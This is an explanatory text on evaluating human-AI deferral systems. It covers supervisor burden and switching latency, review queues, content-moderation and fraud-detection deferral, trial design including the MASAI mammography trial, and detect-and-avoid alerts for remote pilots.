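| Burden if L = 0 | 34 | 43 |
| Burden if L = 1 | 87 | 64 |
| Burden if L = 10 | 564 | 253 |

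If switching takes no time, SafeDAgger is less work for the supervisor. LazyDAgger is less work once L exceeds a value that Hoque and colleagues call the cutoff latency:

Cutoff latency = extra time in control ÷ switches avoided

The cutoff latency here is 9 ÷ 32, or 0.28 of an action. In their simulations, where a program played the supervisor, the cutoff varied from 0 to 7.6 actions depending on the task. An evaluator can use the cutoff to compare two policies without knowing L exactly. If the cutoff is 0.28 and a switch clearly takes longer than one action, the evaluator doesn't need to measure L more precisely.

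The burden formula does not account for whether the task succeeds. LazyDAgger needed 5.4 supervisor actions per successful trial and SafeDAgger needed 17, so LazyDAgger was arguably better here even if switching took no time. Each method had only ten trials, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why LazyDAgger succeeded in eight and SafeDAgger in two.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, defines the burden as C × (L + I), where I is the number of actions per intervention. C now counts only switches to the human, and L covers both directions, so a latency of 10 here corresponds to 5 in the earlier formula. The supervisor sets a budget for how often the robots may ask for help, and the method adjusts its thresholds to fit. Ten people tried it while supervising three simulated robots and doing a separate concentration task. They performed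 58% better on that task than with the next best method, and the robots performed 80% better.

### When the task cannot pause

The LazyDAgger formula treats latency only as lost working time. Hoque and colleagues state that this assumes the task can pause while control changes hands. For example, fabric on a table stays where it is until the supervisor arrives.

An aircraft can't wait like that. At 900 km/h it covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds, and two aircraft flying towards each other at that speed get 5 kilometres closer. Any delay in switching uses up time available to act. When pilots have to respond to a collision-avoidance alert within seconds, a slow switch may leave them no time to decide. Adding a few units of burden for the delay doesn't represent that outcome.

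In such tasks, frequent switching also makes a late handover more likely. If each handover independently has a 15% chance of overrunning its time budget, the chance that at least one overruns is 28% with two handovers and 80% with ten. Longer interventions are therefore even more attractive in flight than at a workbench, as long as staying in control doesn't overload or tire the human.

An evaluation for a task that can't pause should report latency twice, once as part of the supervisor's workload and once as part of recovery time, because a policy can improve one and worsen the other. For example, batching minor requests means the supervisor switches tasks less often, but the earliest request in each batch has to wait.

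### Queues

Requests also wait when the human is busy with another case. Suppose an operator needs five minutes per case on average and can therefore clear 12 an hour. Cases arrive at random, the time each one needs varies randomly too, and the operator takes them in order. In this simple queue, the average time from deferral to decision is:

Average minutes per case = 60 ÷ (12 − deferrals per hour)

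The table also gives the share of cases that take longer than half an hour.

| Deferrals per hour | Operator busy | Average time per case | Over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 min | 5% |
| 8 | 67% | 15 min | 14% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 min | 37% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 min | 61% |

At 12 deferrals an hour, the operator in theory has just enough time to handle every case, but the queue still grows without limit because minutes that pass without a case can't be used later.

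If the system receives 100 cases an hour, going from 6 deferrals an hour to 10 reduces coverage from 94% to 90%. This small step along the risk–coverage curve probably lowers selective risk, but it triples the average time per deferred case, and about twelve times as many cases miss a half-hour deadline.

A fixed penalty for delay, such as the term d in team cost, does not work here because each deferral also delays the cases behind it. At 6 deferrals an hour, each additional case adds about 20 minutes of delay in total, including its own. At 10 an hour, it adds three hours, made up of half an hour for the case's own time in the system and two and a half hours of delay to other cases. A deferral policy therefore has to take into account how busy the human is.

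### A deferral rule that looks at the queue

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) designed a deferral rule that accounts for congestion in the review queue. Their example is a platform such as Facebook, which reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023. A model decides immediately whether a new post stays up, and the rule decides whether to add it to the review queue. A reviewer who gets to the post corrects any mistake. Until then, a harmful post the model left up keeps doing harm, and a harmless post it removed stays hidden.

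Each type of post has a lifetime, after which nobody looks at it and a review can no longer help. This lifetime acts as a time budget. With full knowledge of how harmful each type tends to be, the rule defers a post when:

weight × expected loss per period without review × lifetime ≥ posts of the same type already waiting

The left side is the loss a review could prevent. The right side stands for the delay one more post would cause, which grows with the queue. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type.

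In one of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, there are two types of posts, and harm varies from post to post. The first type is mostly harmless, so the model leaves it up, losing about 0.08 per period on average because a few of these posts are harmful. The second is borderline, and the model's best guess loses about 0.35 per period. Over a lifetime of 500 periods, the expected losses are 42 and 175. If the weight is 0.03, the rule defers a mostly harmless post only when at most one such post is waiting, and a borderline post only when at most five borderline posts are waiting. Reviewers therefore see both types in quiet periods and mainly borderline posts in busy periods.

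A fixed threshold can't adapt in this way. Reviewers in the simulation can finish 0.45 posts per period for 4,000 periods, then only 0.1 per period for the next 1,000, and this cycle repeats. A policy that always defers borderline posts sends them 0.4 per period. The queue grows by about 300 posts while capacity is low and shrinks by only 200 while it is high, so each cycle adds about 100 posts. Reviewers end up spending their time on old posts that nobody sees any more.

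In a simulation, Lykouris and Weng compared their rule with five that ignored the backlog, including one that adjusted to the current number of reviewers and arrivals. Their rule stayed close to an idealised benchmark, and the others did far worse, particularly when posts had long lifetimes. The simulation matches the assumptions of the theory, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how much a real platform would gain.

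With deferral, the model receives correct labels only for posts that reviewers have seen, so it can keep misjudging a type of post that never looks urgent enough to defer. In another simulation, a simpler learning rule sent reviewers no posts of one type, although the model was misclassifying that type. To address this, Lykouris and Weng's rule reserves a small part of the reviewers' time for posts whose labels would help the model learn, with at most one such post waiting at a time.

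The main weakness is that Lykouris and Weng assume reviewers make no errors. They account for waiting time, which learning-to-defer methods usually omit, but leave out the human errors those methods were designed to include. They list imperfect reviewers as a question for future work. A full measure of team outcomes should include both waiting time and human error, and the two may interact, since a reviewer with 200 posts waiting might hurry and make more mistakes.

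### Who is available

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) raises two further problems with capacity. Its example is fraud detection in online shops, where a model checks thousands of purchases a day and analysts review perhaps 5% of them.

Standard learning to defer assigns each case separately to whoever is most likely to get it right. Suppose there are 100 easy and 100 hard cases, and each of two analysts has time for 100. Ana is right on 95% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones, and Ben on 94% and 60%. Because Ana is better at both kinds, the standard rule gives her all 200 cases, twice as many as she can handle. They get 155 right if Ana takes the easy cases and Ben the hard ones, but 184 if they swap. Ana should therefore take the cases where her advantage is greatest, and identifying those requires considering all the cases and both analysts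 together. Leitão and colleagues call capacity management a blind spot of learning to defer. Lykouris and Weng address part of this problem with a queue, but they treat all reviewers as equally skilled.

The other problem arises when analysts are unavailable and the model has to decide the cases it usually defers. A model trained together with its deferral rule can be poor at those cases, and Leitão and colleagues warn that performance will suffer badly. They suggest training the model on all cases first and the deferral rule afterwards. Their paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how large the drop in performance would be, or how much accuracy would be lost by training separately when analysts are available.

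An evaluation can estimate that loss by letting the model answer the deferred cases as well and reporting its error rate on them.

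## Designing a trial that compares deferral policies

Human errors and waiting times both depend on the policy in force, so the direct way to compare two policies is to run each with real people and count what goes wrong. The trial should assign policies to cases, shifts or people at random. Otherwise, a policy that runs in a quiet month or with the best radiologists will look better than it is.

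### Choosing the arms

The groups that a trial compares are its arms. Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Policy A and human alone | Does the policy improve on work without AI? |
| Policy A and model alone | Do the human reviews prevent enough errors to justify them? |
| Policy A and AI advice on every case | Is it better to divide the cases than to let people decide all of them with advice? |
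| Policy A and policy B | Which cases should people get? |

Few trials need every arm. Evaluators can test the model-alone arm without participants by running the model on all the cases and comparing its answers with the correct ones. A hospital that has already decided to defer a fifth of its scans, and only wants to know which fifth, needs to compare only policies A and B.

Evaluators easily forget to include an arm in which clinicians get advice on every case. Without that arm, the gain of about four points in treatment accuracy in the clinician experiment would have seemed to come entirely from deferral, although advice alone produced about half of it.

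Policies A and B should look the same to the people who work with them. If only A's scans arrive with a notice, the trial tests the notice as well as the choice of scans. If the screens are identical, radiologists needn't know which policy deferred a scan, so their opinions of the policies can't influence their answers.

### Cases, shifts or operators

Randomizing cases is usually the cheapest design. The trial randomly assigns each scan to policy A or B, the same radiologists work under both, and differences in difficulty even out over a few thousand scans. This works only if the policy applied to one case doesn't affect the outcome of another, which isn't true when cases share a queue.

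The operator in the queueing example can clear 12 cases an hour, and the system receives 100. Policy A defers 6 cases an hour and policy B defers 10. If each ran alone, deferred cases would take 10 minutes on average under A and 30 minutes under B. If a trial randomly assigns half the cases to each policy, the operator receives 8 deferred cases an hour in a single queue, and these cases take 15 minutes on average whichever policy deferred them. The trial would find no difference in delay, even though the delay under B is three times as long as under A when each runs alone.

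Randomizing whole shifts solves this, as long as each shift starts with an empty queue. But people can still carry habits from one shift to the next. In the galaxy experiment, the mix of images changed how readily people gave each answer, so a radiologist who spent Monday on policy A's cases may bring adjusted expectations to policy B's cases on Tuesday. Some effects, such as growing trust in the model or a habit of ignoring notices, build up over weeks. To measure those, the trial has to randomize operators and keep each on one policy throughout. That requires more people, because a skilled radiologist now improves the results of only one arm.

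### What ordinary records can show

Often a policy is already running and nobody randomized anything. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, worked out what the records of such a system can show. They start from the idea that every case has two potential outcomes, one if the human decides it and one if the model does. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then:

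Effect of deferring a case = human's score − model's score

The effect of deferring a case to the human is 1 if only the human would be right, −1 if only the model would be right, and 0 otherwise. Usually only one of them answers each case.

In the easier situation, the model can also answer the deferred cases at no cost, as on a platform that moderates posts automatically. Both answers then exist for every deferred case, and averaging the effects gives the human's accuracy on those cases minus the model's. For the invented scans:

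| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Human right on deferred scans | 80% | 92% |
| Model right on the same scans | 74% | 78% |
| Average effect of deferral | 6 points | 14 points |
| Gain in team accuracy over the model alone | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |

The last row is the average effect multiplied by the share of scans deferred, here a fifth. Palomba and colleagues criticise earlier work for looking only at the team's accuracy. The criticism is a little strong because, as they acknowledge, anyone who knows the deferral rate and the model's own accuracy can convert team accuracy into the average effect, and vice versa. But the average effect is more useful for deciding whether reviews are worthwhile, because it equals the largest delay penalty, d, at which deferral is still justified.

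Records collected under one deferral policy don't show how people would have handled the cases the model kept. For example, if the model reads children's scans itself under policy A but defers them to radiologists under policy B, policy A's records aren't enough to work out policy B's results, because the radiologists working under A never saw those scans.

The comparison is harder when the model's answers exist only for the cases it kept. The system's owner may refuse to show an auditor what the model would have answered on the cases it deferred, or running the model may be expensive. A hospital that uses a model for work doctors used to do has the reverse problem, because it lacks the doctors' answers on the automated cases.

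Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, a method that compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. Many policies compute a reject score, which is higher when the human is more likely than the model to be right, and defer every case above a threshold. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Sort the cases by reject score.
2. Fit one line to the model's accuracy on cases just below the threshold and another to the human's accuracy on cases just above it, giving the closest cases the most weight.
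3. Measure the jump between the two lines at the threshold.

If the model's line reaches the threshold at 82% and the radiologists' line starts there at 85%, deferral adds 3 percentage points for scans at the threshold. Scans with nearly equal scores should be about equally hard, so the difference comes from whether the model or a radiologist decided them.

The estimate holds only near the threshold. Scans with very high scores have only the radiologists' answers, so there is nothing to compare them with. The model might have been right on 80% of those scans or on 20%, and extending the model's line that far would be guesswork.

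A positive jump means that the policy should defer more cases, and a negative one means that it should defer fewer. At the threshold with the highest team accuracy, the jump should be about zero, because it no longer matters who decides the next case. If delay matters, the target is d instead of zero. An excellent policy and a useless one can both produce an estimate of zero, so the method is good for adjusting a threshold but poor for judging a whole policy.

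The method assumes that nothing else would abruptly change the human's or the model's accuracy at the threshold. Palomba and colleagues warn that this could fail if experts put extra effort into deferred cases. Some tests can cast doubt on the assumption, though none can prove it. Evaluators can check whether unusually many scores lie just to one side of the threshold, which suggests manipulation. They can also check whether patients on the two sides differ in age, and whether similar jumps appear at scores where the decision-maker stays the same. The framework also assumes that cases don't affect each other, so a shared queue can distort the estimates.

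Palomba and colleagues tried both methods on seven deferral systems and five datasets, using recorded or simulated human answers. When both the human's and the model's answers were known, the average effect of deferral usually grew as the policy deferred fewer cases. On CIFAR-10H, people were 1.9 points more accurate than the model over all photographs, but 26.5 points more accurate on the tenth that the best system deferred at 90% coverage. For hate speech, the figures were 1.9 and 29.5 points. On photographs of galaxies, deferral had a negative effect at coverages below 70% and no statistically significant benefit above that.

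Palomba and colleagues also split the chest X-rays by sex. At 80% coverage, deferral raised accuracy on the men's deferred images by 26 percentage points, while the effect for women was smaller and not statistically significant. They conclude that deferral benefits men but not women. That goes too far, because an effect can miss significance for lack of data, and the whole test set had fewer than 900 images. The result is a good reason to collect more images of women.

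Regression discontinuity worked well on the synthetic data, which had about 10,000 test cases. The estimated jump at the deferral cutoff was −36 points at 20% coverage, not distinguishable from zero at 40% and 50%, and +49 points at 60%. Consistent with these estimates, team accuracy peaked between 40% and 50% coverage. On the real datasets, which had roughly 900 to 5,000 test cases, most estimates were not significant. A hospital with a few hundred deferred scans is unlikely to get a significant estimate from this method.

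A randomized trial avoids the problem of missing answers. If each scan is randomly assigned to policy A or B, blurred images go to a radiologist half the time and to the model the other half, no matter how far their scores are from any threshold.

### How many cases

For two arms with error rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula is:

Cases per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Policies A and B have team error rates of 4.8% and 3.2%. To compare them, the trial needs about 7.85 × 0.0767 / 0.000256 ≈ 2,350 scans per arm, where 0.0767 is the sum of p(1 − p) for the two error rates and 0.000256 is the square of their difference. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none.

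Most of those scans tell the evaluator nothing new about people, because the model decides four fifths of them. It is cheaper to score the model's errors offline, on scans whose correct answers are already known, and recruit radiologists only for the deferred scans. The calculation then has to allow for policy B's extra model errors. To break even, B needs human error on deferred scans to be 4 points lower than under A, as in the earlier comparison of the two policies. The expected rates are 20% under A and 8% under B, and that 12-point gap exceeds the break-even value by 8 points:

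Cases per arm = 7.85 × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.92] ÷ 0.08² ≈ 290

A trial that tested the 12-point gap against zero, rather than against the break-even value, would need only about 130 scans per arm. But it would show only that people make fewer errors on B's pile, and the team could still make more errors with B.

The shortcut saves less human work than it seems to, sparing radiologists 180 of the roughly 470 deferred scans they would read per arm in the full trial. It also needs a large archive, because the break-even value depends on just 16 model errors per 1,000 scans, 12 on blurred images and 4 on children's. The 95% range for that value is about 0 to 8 points with 1,000 archived scans and about 3 to 5 points with 10,000.

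Both sizes assume independent answers. If the trial randomizes radiologists, the evaluator has to multiply the number of cases by:

1 + (cases per radiologist − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between radiologists. If each reads 50 scans and ρ is 0.02, the factor is almost 2, so each arm needs about 575 scans and 12 radiologists. With the same ρ, each arm needs at least six radiologists, however many scans each one reads. If each radiologist works under both policies in different shifts, most of the differences between radiologists cancel out.

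Comparing the team with the human alone can take many more scans. Radiologists alone were wrong on 5% of the invented scans, and the team with policy A was wrong on 4.8%. Detecting that difference would take about 183,000 scans per arm. The reason to use A is that radiologists read fewer scans, so the hospital could run a non-inferiority trial, which tests only whether A is worse by more than an agreed margin. With a margin of one percentage point and a true error rate of 5% in both arms, about 7,500 scans per arm would be enough.

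### Mammograms with one reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden tested using an AI score to decide how much human reading each mammogram received. It compared this with the standard method in European screening programmes, where two radiologists normally read every examination. The trial took place at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the design.

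A computer assigned each examination to one of the two groups after the images had been taken. In the AI group, commercial software scored the examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. A single radiologist read each examination scoring 1 to 9, and two read each one scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for examinations scoring 8 or more they could switch on marks around suspicious areas after a first look. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read. This allowed the trial to randomize examinations individually without making radiologists switch methods within a session.

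The software failed to score a few hundred examinations in the AI group, and these received standard reading. Hernström and colleagues still counted them in the AI group, which is the right choice because a hospital that adopts the scheme will have such failures too.

The primary outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Counting them requires long follow-up, but it reveals cancers that everyone missed at screening. The table combines the 2025 results with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

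| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings and had 29% more cancers found at screening, with almost the same number of false alarms. Hernström and colleagues counted readings but did not time them, so the time saved depends on whether a reading with AI takes longer.

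The interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. It did not establish a decrease, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but screening found 76 more cancers while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced only after two years, or never. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive early type, which is somewhat reassuring.

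Learning may also have affected the result, since Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got better at using the AI as the trial went on. AI-supported reading found 20% more cancers than standard reading in the first 80,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the early detection rates as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Combined with the final totals, these rates imply that AI-supported reading found roughly 60% more cancers than standard reading among the last 26,000 women. A larger gap later in the trial is consistent with learning, but a change of this size could also be due to chance.

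The trial can't show which part of the scheme helped, because the AI group got a new allocation of readers, visible risk scores and marks on the images at once. The researchers showed the scores so that radiologists would be less inclined to flag low-risk examinations and more inclined to flag high-risk ones. A third arm, with two readers and AI support for every examination, would have separated the effect of the support from that of using one fewer reader.

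### Triage and full deferral

A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the model's coverage was zero. The AI's risk score determined whether there was a second reader, and radiologists could overrule the AI at any risk level. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose examinations the software had put in its highest risk category. Under full deferral, the model's answers on the cases it keeps are final and unreviewed. MASAI therefore provides no estimate of how many errors would go unnoticed in those cases.

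A trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, it included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. The AI cleared low-risk examinations alone, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Standard double reading of all examinations ran in parallel, so each woman served as her own control, and radiologists could find cancers in examinations the AI had cleared.

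The AI scheme reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women. Coverage was about two thirds, although the model could only clear women, not recall them. In some other schemes, called decision referral in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, the software also recalls the highest-scoring women by itself.

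Trials that test different uses of AI shouldn't be pooled into one estimate of its effect. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI and a study that gave AI support to single readers. The review calculates a pooled detection ratio of 1.13 but advises against using it, because the three studies tested different uses of AI.

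### Cost, participants and new models

Trials cost money, their results depend on who took part, and the model may change before the results arrive. MASAI, for example, took nearly five years from the first examination to the final paper, and it tested one version of one product with 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced. Many Swedish regions had begun to introduce AI-supported screening by the time Lund University announced the final results.

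The amount of work a trial requires varies widely, however. MASAI needed 100,000 women because interval cancers affect fewer than two in 1,000. The trial of policies A and B needs about 1,150 readings if it randomizes radiologists, which would take 96 hours at five minutes per reading. In a hospital with 50,000 scans a year, choosing B over A would prevent 800 errors annually. A trial can also run within ordinary work, as MASAI did by using its radiologists' normal sessions. Its AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings than the control group.

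Evaluators can reuse much of the material. They can score each new model on the same labelled archive, provided the model wasn't trained on it. They can also use old human readings to simulate policies and choose which ones to test in a trial. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* describes how researchers did this with 15,987 examinations from an earlier Córdoba trial. They simulated a scheme in which AI clears the least suspicious examinations, and the later trial tested that idea with patients.

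Another efficient design is to hide the AI's opinion from the human readers. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the radiologists who made the standard decisions couldn't see the AI's output, so the researchers could combine it with the same readings in several ways. Such readings have the same limits as other recorded human labels.

After a model update, the old trial still provides human answers for cases that were deferred before and still are, and the archive shows the model's errors on the cases it now keeps. Only the human answers for newly deferred cases are unknown, and a worst-case calculation can limit how much they add to team error. If the update makes policy B defer an extra 0.5% of all scans, team error can exceed the value calculated from the known cases by at most 0.5 points, even if radiologists get all of those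 extra scans wrong. B would still be ahead of A, because its lead is 1.6 points. The bound holds only if radiologists treat the other deferred scans as they did before, so it suits small updates.

| Change | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| New model, nearly the same cases deferred | Offline scoring and the worst-case calculation |
| Slightly different threshold | Offline scoring, plus regression discontinuity if there are enough cases |
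| New clinic or scanner | A small trial there, focused on unfamiliar cases |
| Different kind of case deferred | A new trial |
| New message or visible advice | A new trial |
| Less experienced reviewers | A new trial with such reviewers |
| Many more deferrals per hour | A new trial, randomized by shift |

A hospital that expects frequent updates can run a small permanent trial by randomly assigning a few shifts each month to the previous version of the policy. If reviewers start to ignore deferral notices or the set of deferred scans changes, the trial will detect the effect on errors only slowly. At 300 scans a month in each arm, a difference as large as that between policies A and B would take about eight months to detect.

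## Assessment in flight and air traffic simulators

The remote pilot of an uncrewed aircraft sits at a control station on the ground and can't look out of a cockpit window for other traffic. Instead, a detect-and-avoid system tracks nearby aircraft by radar and radio, predicts which will come too close, and alerts the pilot, who then has to choose a manoeuvre and send it to the aircraft in time.

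Evaluators can treat a collision alert as a deferral, because the system passes a decision to a pilot who has limited time to make it. The system gives no alert for most nearby aircraft. Missing an aircraft on a collision course is a silent failure, and alerting the pilot to one that would have passed safely is an unnecessary deferral. After a justified alert, the outcome depends on how quickly and how well the pilot responds.

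Detect-and-avoid alerts only partly resemble a model's deferrals. The pilot is in command both before and after the alert, can watch the traffic on a screen and may act before any alarm sounds. Many systems also show which headings to avoid, so the alert resembles a deferral that comes with the model's advice. A detect-and-avoid system alerts because it predicts that two aircraft will come close, whereas selective prediction defers because the model's confidence in its answer is low. Studies of these alerts are therefore good evidence on how people handle urgent requests from a machine, but they don't test whether a learned model defers at the right moments.

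### Well clear

Aviation rules require pilots to stay "well clear" of other aircraft, and a pilot in a cockpit judges by eye what that means. A computer needs numbers. Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, used a definition in which two aircraft lose well clear when all of the following hold:

- On their present courses, they would pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
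- Their altitudes differ by less than 450 feet.
- Modified tau, a rough estimate of the time until they come within 4,000 feet of each other, is below 35 seconds.

With distances in feet, the formula is:

Modified tau = (distance² − 4,000²) ÷ (distance × closing speed)

Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 300 knots lose well clear while they are still about 18,600 feet (three nautical miles) apart. A loss of well clear is therefore an early failure, far short of a crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration counts an encounter as a near mid-air collision only when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

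The system in this study issued a corrective alert up to 75 seconds before a predicted loss of well clear, which gave the pilot time to ask air traffic control for permission to manoeuvre. At 25 seconds it issued a warning alert, which meant the pilot should manoeuvre at once. Both times are time budgets, measured to the loss of well clear rather than to a collision.

### Pilots in the simulator

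Aviation researchers evaluate these systems in stages. They first put pilots in a simulator and record how long the pilots take to respond and how often they lose well clear. From these records they build a pilot response model, a set of delays and decision rules that stands in for the pilot. They then run the model through thousands of encounters in fast-time simulation and compute a risk ratio, which is the collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it.

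Mueller and colleagues at NASA ran the first stage with 16 military pilots. Each pilot flew four missions, each with a different display, and met six to eight aircraft per mission. The table shows the share of predicted losses that became actual losses.

| Display | What the pilot saw | Losses of well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Traffic and alerts | just under 20% |
| Vector planner | Also a pointer for testing a heading | about 10% |
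| Stratway+ | Coloured bands over the headings and altitudes to avoid | 6% |
| Omni Bands | Bands that also showed the level of alert | 4% |

Both displays with bands did significantly better than the information-only display. Longer warnings did not make up for the lack of this guidance. Even with 70 to 80 seconds of warning, pilots who had only information failed to stay well clear in 9 of 36 encounters, compared with 8 of 96 for the other three displays combined.

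Pilots lost well clear in 36 of 60 encounters when the first reliable alert came less than 10 seconds before the predicted loss, compared with 4 of 15 when it came 10 to 20 seconds before. Santiago and Mueller (2015), in *Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System’s Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear*, had already found a strong correlation between warning time and success across 21 pilots and eight designs.

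Most of the losses after short warnings don't appear in the table of displays, because Mueller and colleagues counted only losses for which they held the pilot responsible. They left out those where the other aircraft had turned or accelerated too late for the pilot to react. This is reasonable for comparing displays, since no display could have helped much. But a measure of team outcomes should include these losses, because the aircraft come just as close whoever is to blame.

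The researchers assigned all the losses in the Omni Bands row to the pilots, a choice they call debatable. These losses happened as the two aircraft were already moving apart, and the software gave no alert because it treated diverging aircraft as no threat. Without that flaw, the best display might have had no losses.

*An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Fern, Rorie and colleagues, splits the responses of 12 pilots into timed stages, from the alert, through the request to the controller and the controller's approval, to the moment the pilot sends the manoeuvre. Timing each stage shows where delays occur, which counting losses does not. If most of the delay is radio contact with a controller, for instance, a better display can do little to reduce it. In the study, displays with more information shortened the overall response, but moving the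 traffic display to a separate screen made no significant difference.

### Working out a risk ratio

The simulator sessions alone can't provide the risk ratio. Sixteen pilots flying four missions met roughly 400 to 500 aircraft, and none of the losses of well clear became a near mid-air collision. By the rule for error-free trials, that result is still compatible with a near mid-air collision rate of about 0.7% per encounter. The researchers also scripted the encounters to cause trouble, so their mix didn't match the traffic a real flight would meet.

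Wu and Lee, in *Impact of Airborne Radar Uncertainties on Detect-and-Avoid Systems’ Performance*, show how the later stages work. They combined a day of projected drone flights over the United States, totaling 20,000 flight hours, with radar tracks of light aircraft recorded in 2012. They counted each close approach between a drone and a light aircraft as an encounter and collected more than 72,000.

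The pilot response model came from experiments with real pilots. The simulated pilot takes 5 seconds to notice an alert and form a plan. If the alert is corrective, the pilot then spends 11 seconds talking to air traffic control. Entering and sending the manoeuvre takes another 3 seconds, so the total is 19 seconds for a corrective alert and 8 for a warning. The pilot then makes the smallest turn that resolves the conflict, goes left if neither side is better, and reconsiders every 6 seconds while the alert lasts.

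Researchers run each encounter twice, once with the pilot following the system's guidance and once with the pilot doing nothing. The risk ratio is:

Risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 10,000 simulated encounters end in a near mid-air collision if the pilot does nothing, and 10 do if the pilot follows the guidance:

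(10 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (200 ÷ 10,000) = 0.05

The pilot and the system together remove 95% of the risk. But this assumes that the pilot always responds. If pilots ignore one alert in ten, whatever the encounter, those encounters keep their full risk and the ratio becomes:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

The risk is then almost three times as high, with no change to the system. The estimate is also less precise than 10,000 encounters might suggest, because it rests on ten events. That count is consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.09.

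Even with 72,000 encounters, Wu and Lee's ratios for near mid-air collisions were too uncertain to show a trend, except that perfect sensors gave lower values. They relied mostly on the same ratio for losses of well clear, using a smaller protected zone with a radius of 2,200 feet. This ratio was 7.3% with perfect sensors and about twice that with realistic radar errors. A safety margin that widened with the uncertainty of the radar track brought the ratio back below 10%.

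The wider margin also triggered alerts in more encounters and increased the number of manoeuvres by more than 20%. In deferral terms, the system lowered its coverage to reduce its silent failures. The extra alerts had no effect on the simulated pilot, whose response time stays the same however many false alarms occur. Real pilots may respond more slowly after repeated false alarms.

The risk ratio compares a system with a pilot who does nothing, but the rules expect a pilot in a cockpit to see and avoid other aircraft. A system could therefore have a good risk ratio and still do worse than a pilot in a cockpit. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation*, from a university research programme sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration, reports flight tests of how well pilots see other aircraft, which is the information needed to compare the two.

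### Too many alerts near an airport

Aircraft fly much closer together around an airport than en route, so a system built for open airspace will raise many alerts there about traffic that poses no danger. In *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues tested how this affects pilots. Eighteen pilots each flew 18 simulated approaches to the airport at Santa Rosa, California. The researchers scripted 216 conflicts, of which 210 set off an alert. Alerts also went off for 326 aircraft that were not part of any scripted conflict, most of which were flying the airport's normal circuit at a safe distance.

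The table compares the pilots' average response times with those from an earlier en-route experiment by Rorie and colleagues, which Fern and colleagues use as their reference, and with the delays in Wu and Lee's model.

| | Corrective alert | Warning alert |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lee's simulated pilot | 19 s | 8 s |
| Pilots en route | 18 s | 10 s |
| Pilots near the airport | 33 s | 20 s |
| Intended time before loss of well clear | 55 s | 25 s |

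Near the airport, pilots lost well clear in 34% to 39% of the conflicts, depending on the display, compared with 1% to 3% en route. The losses were also more severe. In 17 of the losses that the researchers attributed to the pilot, the other aircraft got more than halfway into the protected zone, while no loss en route went beyond 30%. The most common cause was hesitation, where the pilot had enough time but acted too late.

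A pilot who takes 20 seconds to answer a warning has 5 seconds left, enough for an aircraft turning at 3 degrees per second to change course by 15 degrees. Wu and Lee's model predicts a faster response, which would leave 17 seconds. The model fits the en-route pilots well, but using its delays to simulate airport traffic would give a risk ratio that is much too favourable. Evaluators who reuse a response model should first check that its data came from similar traffic and a similar rate of alerts.

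Fern and colleagues think that pilots hesitated because they could no longer tell from the alerts which aircraft were dangerous. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in more than alert frequency. Conflicts near the airport developed faster, so corrective alerts lasted 8 seconds on average instead of the intended 30. The researchers had also told pilots that the system might not suit the area and that they should use their own judgment. And two of the three displays showed some serious alerts only as advice to monitor traffic, which would slow any pilot's response.

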